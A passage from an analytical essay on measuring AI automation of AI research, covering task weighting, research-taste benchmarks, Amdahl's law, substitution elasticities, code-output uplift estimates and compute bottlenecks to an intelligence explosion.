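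They also mention a broader version, the network-adjusted capital share, which would measure how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. A laboratory with no staff would have a capital share of 100%, yet it would still depend on the people who work in chip factories and power stations. The broader measure is useful for judging whether an AI system could carry on without people, but the presence of workers in chip factories would do little to reassure a rival state that fears a sudden jump in capabilities.

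The capital share is least informative near full automation. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck could dramatically accelerate progress while barely changing their metrics. Suppose a laboratory resembles the automated example lab but spends ten times as much on experiments. Its capital share is 98% while people direct the research. If agents took over research direction at a tenth of the cost, the share would rise to 99%.

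## Weighting tasks by importance

Weighting tasks by hours or money gives little weight to a quick, inexpensive decision that determines what everyone else works on. Importance weights are meant to correct this by reflecting how much each task contributes to progress. But "contributes" could mean at least three things, which lead to different weights.

### Three tests of importance

The removal test measures how much progress a laboratory would lose if nobody did a task at all. The example lab would lose almost all of its progress if nearly any task were removed. Most programs don't work without debugging, working programs sit idle unless someone or something launches the runs, and without research direction nobody assigns the chips to anything. There are a few exceptions, since a laboratory could stop searching earlier work for a while and merely repeat some old mistakes. But if the loss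 is close to 100% for each of the 20 tasks, the test can't rank them by importance. Each task gets a weight of about 1/20, and AI's share is back at 90%.

The quality test weights each task by how much progress the laboratory would lose if an average researcher did it instead of an excellent one. Suppose experts estimate that the example lab would lose 20% of its progress with average research direction, 10% with average interpretation of results, and 20% with average work on the other 18 tasks combined. Scaling these losses to add up to 100 gives weights of 40, 20 and 40. AI does only the 18 tasks, so its share of the total weight is 40%.

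This test depends on how much researchers differ in skill. If they were all equally good at research direction, that task would have no weight, even though the laboratory couldn't do without it.

The marginal test measures how much progress the laboratory would lose if it did slightly less of the task, say 1% less. By Hulten's theorem, this gives the same weights as cost does in an efficient laboratory, so it adds information only if the laboratory spends its money inefficiently.

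| Test | The 18 tasks that AI does | Interpreting results | Research direction | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: nobody does the task | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Quality: average instead of excellent work | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| Marginal: 1% less, in an efficient laboratory (pay only) | 62 | 15 | 23 | 62% |

All three tests measure how much research would suffer if a task were not done, but a rival state fears how much research would speed up if the task were automated. These effects can differ greatly. For example, a data centre that lost its cooling would have to shut down, but doubling the cooling would not speed up research.

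### Asking people to rate tasks

In O\*NET, the US database of occupations, workers rate how important each task is to their job on a scale from 1 to 5. A task counts as "core" if at least two-thirds of them say it is part of the job and its average rating is 3 or more. Other tasks are "supplemental".

*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O\*NET data. Some of the studies weight tasks by importance ratings, and others by frequency or working time. *GPTs are GPTs* gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

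Neither method would change the example lab's share enough. If the two human tasks were core and the other 18 were supplemental, double weighting would reduce the share from 90% to 18/22, or 82%. With the 1-to-5 ratings as weights, the lowest possible share is 18/28, or 64%, which requires a 5 for both human tasks and a 1 for everything else. The experts gave research direction a weight of 40, which is 18 times the average weight of the automated tasks, but the largest possible ratio between two ratings is 5. Ratings also have the same problem with long lists, because a task split into four entries gets four ratings.

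Putka and colleagues object more broadly to measures built on tasks. Researchers who study job performance also count behaviour that keeps an organisation functioning but falls outside a worker's assigned tasks. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this behaviour much less than the assigned tasks, so studies that leave it out may overstate how much of a job AI can do.

A panel of experts could instead divide 100 points among the tasks. This removes the five-to-one limit, and if a task is split, the panel can split its points. In practice, though, people tend to give a category more points in total when a questionnaire lists more of its parts. The result depends almost entirely on who is on the panel.

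| Rater | The 18 tasks that AI does | Interpreting results | Research direction | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert panel | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| An engineer who thinks good ideas are common and working code is rare | 75 | 10 | 15 | 75% |
| A chief scientist who thinks agents have made everything but judgment cheap | 15 | 25 | 60 | 15% |

These raters are all reasonable, since the researchers Owen interviewed thought that ideas and implementation were both crucial. Because AI does all of the 18 tasks and none of the other two, the example lab's share is the number of points a rater gives the 18 tasks, so the formula adds nothing to the rater's opinion.

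Experienced researchers disagree even about narrower questions than how to weight tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they held with strong confidence. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was still only 77%. Dividing 100 points between debugging and research direction is a much vaguer task, and governments would have a stake in the answer.

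### Records of what worked

Weights can also be based on which contributions produced measured gains, rather than on opinion. The best public data come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) analysed the contest's 77 successive records in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

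METR sorted the records by how obvious the idea behind each one was. The only breakthrough was Muon, a new optimiser (the part of a training program that adjusts the model after each batch of text), which cut training time by 21%. Because speed-ups multiply, their contributions can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where Muon accounts for only about 7% of the total. Changes that METR classed as shallow or moderate, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known method, together made training about 21 times as fast, which is nearly 90% of the total on the same scale. One contributor got a 30% speed-up mostly by switching to a newly released software library.

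On this evidence, flashes of insight look less important than an expert panel might assume. But the weights depend on which benefits and whose work are counted. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon, and speedrun times don't include that benefit. The library switch has the opposite problem, because the person who installed the library gets credit for work that its developers did.

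The record also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much judgment went into avoiding them. And it assigns gains to contributions rather than tasks. Muon needed someone to have the idea, write the code, debug it and check the result, and the record doesn't show how much of the 21% came from each task. Occasionally the credit is clear. Debugging produced the gain when an AI system called Station found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

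### Research taste as a multiplier

Some forecasters account for the importance of tasks in their models of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes research taste as an input in its AI Futures Model. The model's forecast of how fast progress would be once AI does all the coding is highly sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste in a unit that suits such models. It measures how much computing time a researcher's experiments use to reach a given score on a fixed problem. A researcher who needs 10 hours where an expert needs 20 has a multiplier of 2.

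A rough way to value research taste is to estimate how much it multiplies what a lab learns from each experiment. The example lab spends 30 on research direction and 270 on computing power for experiments. If better judgment doubled what the lab learned from each experiment, it would be worth roughly another 270 of computing power, or nine times what the lab spends on direction. The comparison is loose because TasteVal measures experiments run one after another on a single chip, while a lab runs many at once. Still, it suggests that weighting tasks by cost could badly understate the importance of research direction.

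When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, the probability that better taste alone would make AI research speed up faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. They did not test how well AI chooses problems, and the extrapolation assumes that this skill is improving as quickly as AI's ability to design experiments.

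### How much taste AI already has

A heavy weight on research direction makes its automation score matter more. If agents at the example lab took over a quarter of research direction, the unweighted share would rise from 90% to about 91%. With the expert panel's weights, it would rise from 40% to 50%. Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks test software engineering rather than generating and prioritising ideas, but several recent studies do test judgment.

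Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether AI could predict which of two research ideas would work better. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. Their system, which combined a search tool for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on 6,000 older pairs, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. GPT-4.1 without the extra training was right on about 52%.

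For a human comparison, they recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 of the pairs.

| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts did no better than a coin toss, but they spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the system beat the best of them by just two pairs. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which the model could not have seen. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

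Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later reproduced the skill in a much smaller model, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Their model had eight billion parameters and picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their highest score on Wen and colleagues' pairs was 67.5%. Outside language processing, in fields such as speech synthesis, all of Mule and colleagues' models scored below 50%, which is still better than guessing. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing would score 25%.

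Choosing between two ideas that someone else has written down is a small part of research direction. TasteVal tests more of it by having the AI design a series of experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt at each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of an expert's cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

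On well-defined problems, AI can already design experiments better than experts do. But in the strongest human attempts, people interpreted results more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1 did. They first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Clear scoring may also have helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

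None of the 540 AI solutions that were classified contained a truly new component. But neither did any of the human solutions, so the result may reflect the tasks more than the models.

TasteVal gives the researcher the problem, whereas *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let agents choose their own questions. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed experiments and ranked them, and Kanke then had all 415 experiments carried out. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The agents showed little sign of knowing which of their experiments were best. Their top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the ones the agents had written down first.

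*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. This is a little surprising if you expect choosing a direction to be the last thing AI learns. However, matching people's choices is a doubtful test of judgment, since people may have chosen badly. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) measures how often models agree with a paper's authors without treating the authors as right. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed proxy.

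Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of four leading AI companies that found no sign that any of them had left its research agenda or budget to AI agents. A score of 0 for research direction is therefore realistic if it measures how much AI is used, but probably too low if it measures what AI can do.

### Why no fixed weight stays right

The deepest difficulty is that a task's importance depends on which other tasks AI already does. Better panels and longer records would not remove it.

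Suppose one research proposal in ten is good. Before automation, a laboratory has 12 proposals a month and can run 10 experiments. Then agents begin writing proposals, and the laboratory has 1,000 a month to choose from but still only enough chips to run 10 experiments.

| Proposals | Experiments it can run | Good ones run, choosing at random | Good ones run, choosing perfectly | Gain from judgment |
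|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | None |

The people choosing the experiments are no more skilled than before, but their judgment, once a minor advantage, is now the main reason some months go better than others. If the laboratory later gets enough chips to run every experiment, their judgment in choosing between them adds nothing.

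The speedrun shows a similar shift. Only one of its first 20 records, Muon, relied on an idea invented there, and most of the others borrowed or adapted existing techniques. A third of the later records were inventions, probably because contributors had used up much of what they could borrow. In July, METR (2026) used the same contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents would achieve equal improvements. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. Agents did better on small budgets, but even the best fell behind at about $3,000. METR also expects the horizon to be shorter where other agents have already worked, since they will have found the improvements that agents are good at finding. The remaining improvements then deserve more human attention than before.

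Jaffe and Sherburn's calculations support the same conclusion. In their extension of an economic model of AI progress, improving taste makes progress self-sustaining under most assumptions if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the same improvement is enough only under the more favourable assumptions, and it is never enough when experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.

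Weights based on the hours people spent on each task work tolerably well if they are fixed before automation, because they remain an accurate record of what people used to do. Importance weights fixed at the same date would describe a laboratory that chose 10 experiments from 12 proposals, even if automation had since changed the number of proposals. Updating either kind of weight could lower the share of research counted as automated while AI did exactly the same tasks.

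### Whether rough weights beat equal ones

One could reply that equal weights are also a judgment about importance, and an obviously bad one, because they count launching a training run as much as deciding what the laboratory works on. Even rough weights should be better than equal ones.

In the example lab, weights that are all wrong by a factor of two still give a better estimate than equal weights. Suppose the panel's weights of 40, 20 and 40 are correct, so the true share is 40%. Equal weights give 90%, which is 50 percentage points too high. Now suppose a second panel misjudges every weight by a factor of two. In the worst cases, it either doubles the weight of the 18 tasks and halves the other two, which gives 80/110, or 73%, or does the reverse, which gives 20/140, or 14%. Both estimates are bad, but they are closer to 40% than 90% is. To do as badly as equal weights, the second panel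 would have to misjudge every weight by a factor of about 3.7, with every error raising the share.

Even with rough weights, the weighted share also reflects the most important change better than the unweighted share does. If agents took over research direction, the unweighted share would rise by 5 points, from 90% to 95%. The weighted share would rise by 40 points with the correct weights, and by at least 14 points if each weight were off by no more than a factor of two.

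The reply fails if research direction matters less than the panel thinks. If the 18 tasks truly carried 85% of the total weight, equal weights would be off by only five points, while a panel that halved the weight of those tasks and doubled the weight of the rest would arrive at 59%. Equal weights would be more accurate by luck, but nobody would know that in advance.

It also fails if the red line falls within the range of error. With a line at 80%, every rough estimate between 14% and 73% correctly shows that the example lab has not crossed it, while equal weights wrongly show that it has. With a line at 50%, the rough estimates fall on both sides, so a government can get the verdict it wants by choosing the panel.

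## Why a high share can leave the pace in human hands

Importance weights are meant to make the task share reflect the pace of research. The alternative is to weight tasks by the hours they took before automation and calculate separately how much faster research could go. That calculation usually starts with Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

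### Amdahl's law

Take a project that lasts one unit of time, and let AI take over the tasks that used to fill a fraction $s$ of it. If AI does them $k$ times as fast as people did, they now take $s/k$. The other tasks still take $1-s$. The project therefore runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

The right-hand side is the limit when AI's part takes no time. At the example lab, AI does tasks that used to fill 80 of every 100 hours, so the limit is 1/0.2, or 5 times. The share in the law must be a share of working time before automation. Using the unweighted share of 90% would give 10 times, which is too high because the two human tasks fill 20 hours rather than 10. Applying the same arithmetic to a fixed budget gives the 2.6 times found with cost weights.

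| Share of the original hours automated | Hours left out of 100 | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Making AI faster does little once human work takes up most of the project's time. If half the work is automated and AI does it 100 times as fast as people, the project runs 1.98 times as fast. A further hundredfold improvement in the AI would raise that to just under 2.

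Even these limits are too high, because they leave out the time people spend on automated work. The example lab's staff spend 5 hours reviewing what AI does, so the project takes 25 hours and the speed-up is 4 times. If reviewing took 20 hours, the speed-up would be 2.5 times. METR (2026) points out that estimating a research speed-up requires measuring how long people spend prompting AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Better AI may cut this time less than expected, because an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take longer.

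### Whether people can move to the remaining tasks

The fivefold figure also assumes that the people AI has freed can do the remaining work. This is true of a researcher who works alone. Someone who used to spend four days a week on coding and one on thinking can now spend all five on thinking.

A laboratory with specialists is different. Suppose AI has taken over the tasks that eight of its ten people did, while the other two, who were already working full time, interpret results and choose projects. If none of the eight can do that work, and every project needs as much of it as before, the laboratory could save eight salaries but would finish projects at the same rate. If four of the eight can learn the work, six people do it instead of two, and research goes three times as fast.

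An hour-weighted share of 80% is compatible with any speed-up from none to fivefold, depending on how far researchers can take over one another's work. Both ends of that range also assume that tasks are needed in fixed proportions.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

A laboratory can often make do with less of one thing if it has more of another. With cheap coding, for example, it can test a doubtful idea instead of debating it. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

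$$Y = \left[\beta A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta) H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

$Y$ is the laboratory's research output, $A$ is the amount of work done on the automated tasks, and $H$ is the amount done on the human ones. All three equal 1 before automation. The weight of the automated tasks is $\beta$, which is 0.8 at the example lab. The elasticity of substitution between automated and human tasks is $\sigma$, and $\sigma = 0$ again means fixed proportions. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula is undefined, but its limit is $A^{\beta}H^{1-\beta}$, which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

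Suppose human work stays at 1 while the automated tasks become 100 times more productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, both inner exponents are −1, so output is 1/(0.8/100 + 0.2), or 4.8 times what it was. The table also gives results for other elasticities and includes a column for the case where people can move to whichever tasks add most to output.

| Elasticity | People stay in their old tasks | People move freely |
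|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time (no gain) | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 13 times |
| 1 | 40 times | 40 times |
| 2 | 67 times | 80 times |

The last column comes from $[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$, where $g$ is the productivity gain on the automated tasks, here 100. Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives Amdahl's law, the special case in which nothing can substitute for the human tasks but anyone can do them.

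The task share is 80% in every cell, yet output ranges from unchanged to 80 times higher. If the elasticity is below 1, output also has a ceiling however much the AI improves, while at 1 or above it has none. At 0.5, the ceiling is 5 times the original output if people stay on their current tasks and 25 times if they move to the tasks the AI can't do.

Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values draw on estimates of how machines replace labour in whole economies, which may be a poor guide to a few unusual companies. *GATE* (2025), which describes one such model, notes that a single constant elasticity is a simplification, since the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time.

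### Weak links in economics

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is a standard model in economics of how one poor component can spoil everything. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, production takes several essential tasks, and the value of the product depends on their qualities multiplied together.

If people do all 20 of the example lab's tasks at a quality of 0.95, the product is $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36. If AI does 18 of them perfectly, the product rises to 0.90. Perfecting research direction, one of the two tasks left to people, adds 0.02 before automation and 0.05 afterwards, so good direction is worth more as AI gets better at everything else. Poor direction also does more damage after automation. If its quality fell to 0.5, the product would drop to 0.48, even with 18 tasks done perfectly.

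Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can give more care to strategy. This weakens the conclusion that automation brings no gain when specialists cannot take on more projects. If agents take over a research director's routine work, the director may choose better projects, even if the number of projects stays the same.

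Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating another, so firms may automate tasks in bundles even while AI improves smoothly. A laboratory's task share could then stay at 60% for a year and jump to 90% in a month. They also criticise indices that add up task scores with a linear formula, as a task share does, because an average hides which tasks are bottlenecks.

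Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar argument about growth. In their model, whose structure Tadepalli borrows, rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain rapid overall growth while other essential tasks lag. This mechanism also causes cost disease, and it is why they made full automation the condition for explosive growth.

The same thing can happen inside a piece of software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a model whose training depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each uses half the computing power, a tenfold improvement in that one cuts the total computing power needed from 100 to 55, which looks like a sharp acceleration. The next tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. They call this a growth spurt, and expect spurts to be common because AI will be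 better at some parts of model training than others. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

These models need data from a real laboratory, and the most careful attempt to supply it starts from the amount of code written at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research this meant, expressed as "researcher uplift". An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher worked twice as fast at everything.

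Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI has not sped up the rest of their work. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83. Other elasticities give similar answers here, unlike for the example lab, because researchers choose how much time to spend on code.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
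|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will have moved most of their time out of coding. They must then be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code in so few hours, and they have gained a lot of time for other work. If code readily replaces other work, they will have moved time into coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour explains the rise in output. The two effects almost cancel when output has risen about eightfold, but this is a coincidence, and the method would be less robust for a company whose code output had risen fiftyfold.

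The rise in code output also seems to rule out fixed proportions between coding and other research work. If each unit of research needed fixed amounts of both, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their other work by giving it all their time, and they would then want only twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much. Kwa considers an elasticity of substitution below 0.5 unlikely, because it would mean that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding and code more than 23 times as fast.

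That inference depends on the extra code being worth writing. The proportions may instead be nearly fixed, with most of the extra code being surplus. Kwa takes this possibility seriously. People at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Writing code with AI may also be more fun than other work.

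AI also writes longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, real output has risen 4.4-fold rather than eightfold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than the code that matters. This adjustment alone reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, and adding the correction for length reduces it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

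Some other estimates are higher and some are lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew METR had earlier found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported a median of 4 times. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because so much of the code that AI made easy to produce would have little value.

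The effect on research as a whole is smaller still, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed-up equals the multiple by which labour increases, raised to the power 0.55, times the multiple for computing power, raised to the power 0.45. If computing power is unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. This helps to reconcile Kwa's figure with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5.

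Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand. Coding used to take up about half their time, but by these estimates, automating it has made research less than twice as fast.

### The case that people will not hold research back

All of this assumes that the remaining human tasks stay human and stay necessary. There are good reasons to doubt both.

A laboratory can make up for poorer judgment about which experiments to run by running more of them. If a director with excellent judgment picks experiments that succeed half the time, and random choice succeeds one time in ten, a laboratory without the director needs five times as many experiments to get the same results. Agents that make experiments a hundred times cheaper to set up would more than offset that. The record of the nanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this, since nearly 90% of the gains came from tuning settings and adapting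 known methods. On this view, the elasticity is above 1 and there is no ceiling.

AI can also change how the work is organised. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. It shows that a firm may do best to give AI a step in the middle of a chain even if people are better at that step. Suppose ten small experiments each depend on the one before. If a researcher reads each result the next morning, the series takes ten days. An agent that reads the results itself might finish each experiment in two hours. Even if it misread two results and had to repeat those experiments, it would finish the series within 24 hours.

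At the example lab, interpreting results sits between tasks that AI already does, so it is a natural candidate for this. Demirer and colleagues found, consistent with their model, that AI is more likely to perform a step if it also performs the steps next to it. A bottleneck could therefore disappear without AI getting better at the task that caused it.

The remaining human work may also shrink quickly. METR tracks a "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the lengths of METR's tasks and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. A human share of 20% would fall to 8% after one doubling and to about 3% after two.

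A serious weakness of this last estimate is that it assumes AI masters tasks in order of length. On that assumption, a one-hour meeting that decides what a team does for three months would be among the first things automated. If AI takes over short decisions last, the human share of hours could fall just as fast while the bottleneck remained.

The strongest reply is that even if Amdahl's law holds completely, a fivefold speed-up is enormous. A laboratory that worked five times as fast as its rivals for six months would make two and a half years of progress and come out two years ahead. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain would justify expecting powerful AI much sooner. Kwa makes a similar argument about combined gains. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research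 would go about five times as fast, although AI would contribute only a doubling.

Human control of the pace therefore gives a rival government little reassurance unless the pace is slow. The arguments about volume and reorganisation are less secure, because both require many more experiments, which need chips.

### Whether computing power becomes the limit

Waiting for a training run adds to a project's duration but doesn't count as hours of human work. If a project has four weeks of human work followed by a two-week run, automating 80% of the human work cuts the four weeks to 0.8, so the project takes 2.8 weeks instead of 6. That makes it 2.1 times as fast, whereas a calculation based only on human hours would give 5 times.

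A laboratory might respond with smaller or better-chosen experiments. Whether that would be enough depends on another elasticity, the one between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is high if companies buy many more chips per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages.

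Whitfill and Wu's two models gave opposite answers. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But the largest AI models had grown too, so testing an idea at close to full size took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions.

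The difference is enormous. Using Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45 as the weights of labour and computing power, a hundredfold increase in research labour with no new chips would have these effects:

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 13 times |
| 2.58 | 41 times |

Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only intelligence explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next so much easier to find that people alone could have set it off, which they think is unlikely. Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They had 27 observations, and their staff numbers did not separate researchers from salespeople. They also assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, because that was the only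 ratio they had.

Other researchers disagree on the same point. Chan and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, among others, for the possibility that computing power will dampen any acceleration. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider the case where AI has already fully automated research, and ask whether doubling the cumulative research effort would more than double the efficiency of AI software. If it would, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, where anything above 1 is enough. Tadepalli's own estimate, based on how fast AI is getting cheaper to run, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

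Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI-driven acceleration of AI research is to sustaining itself today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's reported fourfold uplift, spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, works out to about 9% per point. Kwa's figure of 2.5 would give about 6%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, and stress that the calculation is very rough.

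They list limits besides chips for experiments. Good training data may run short, and some algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger models, so a laboratory that discovered them early would have to wait for more computing power to benefit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that some bottlenecks go unnoticed until they slow progress. Few people saw how much energy supply would matter until companies began spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

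Participants at the CSET workshop often talked past each other on these questions, which the organisers attributed to four different views of what automation does.

| Picture | What happens to the share AI does | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards 100% | Reaches 10, then 100, then 1,000 times the human pace |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off, because extra research yields too little improvement |
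| Amdahl's law | Stops short of 100% | Stays manageable, held back by what AI cannot do |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over old tasks while people find new ones | May be very fast, with people still central |

A laboratory that reports an 80% share could be on any of these paths. Each side can also explain away later evidence it did not expect. When AI struggles with something simple, such as using a mouse, those who expect an explosion can blame the software tools around it. When AI takes over another tenth of the work, those who expect a plateau can reply that that tenth was the easiest to specify and check.

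### The last few per cent

By Amdahl's law, halving the human work that remains doubles the greatest possible speed-up. Raising the automated share by four points lifts that limit from 5 to 6.25 times if the share starts at 80%, but from 20 to 100 times if it starts at 95%. Small errors in measuring the share therefore matter more when the share is high. If an inspector measures 95%, give or take two points, the limit is between about 14 and 33 times.

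Tadepalli's model gives a higher ceiling because it lets tasks partly replace one another and lets people move to the remaining work. If $\alpha$ is the automated share of working hours, research can reach at most $(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ times what people alone could do. The limit is about 62 times at 80% automation and 370 times at 90%, using Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61 for $\sigma$.

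A laboratory would need unlimited AI labour to reach such a ceiling. It has only as many AI workers as its chips can run, and its output cannot exceed what all its people and AI workers could produce together. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula with an elasticity of 0.5 to compare a laboratory whose chips can do 20 times the work of its human staff with one whose chips can do 1,000 times the work of its staff.

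| Share of hours automated | AI labour 20 times the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 20 times | 93 times |
| 95% | 21 times | 294 times |
| 99% | 21 times | 926 times |
| 100% | 21 times | 1,001 times |

With less AI labour, automating the last 10% of tasks adds almost nothing to output. With more, output triples as the automated share rises from 90% to 95%, and triples again by 99%. Two laboratories that have automated the same share of tasks could therefore differ greatly in how much acceleration is still to come.

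Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that experiments use, and a shortage of them could slow even the laboratory with abundant AI labour. If that shortage limited its research to 30 times the old pace, the laboratory would reach the limit before 90% automation, and handing the rest of the work to AI would not speed up its research.

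## What tests of whole research projects show

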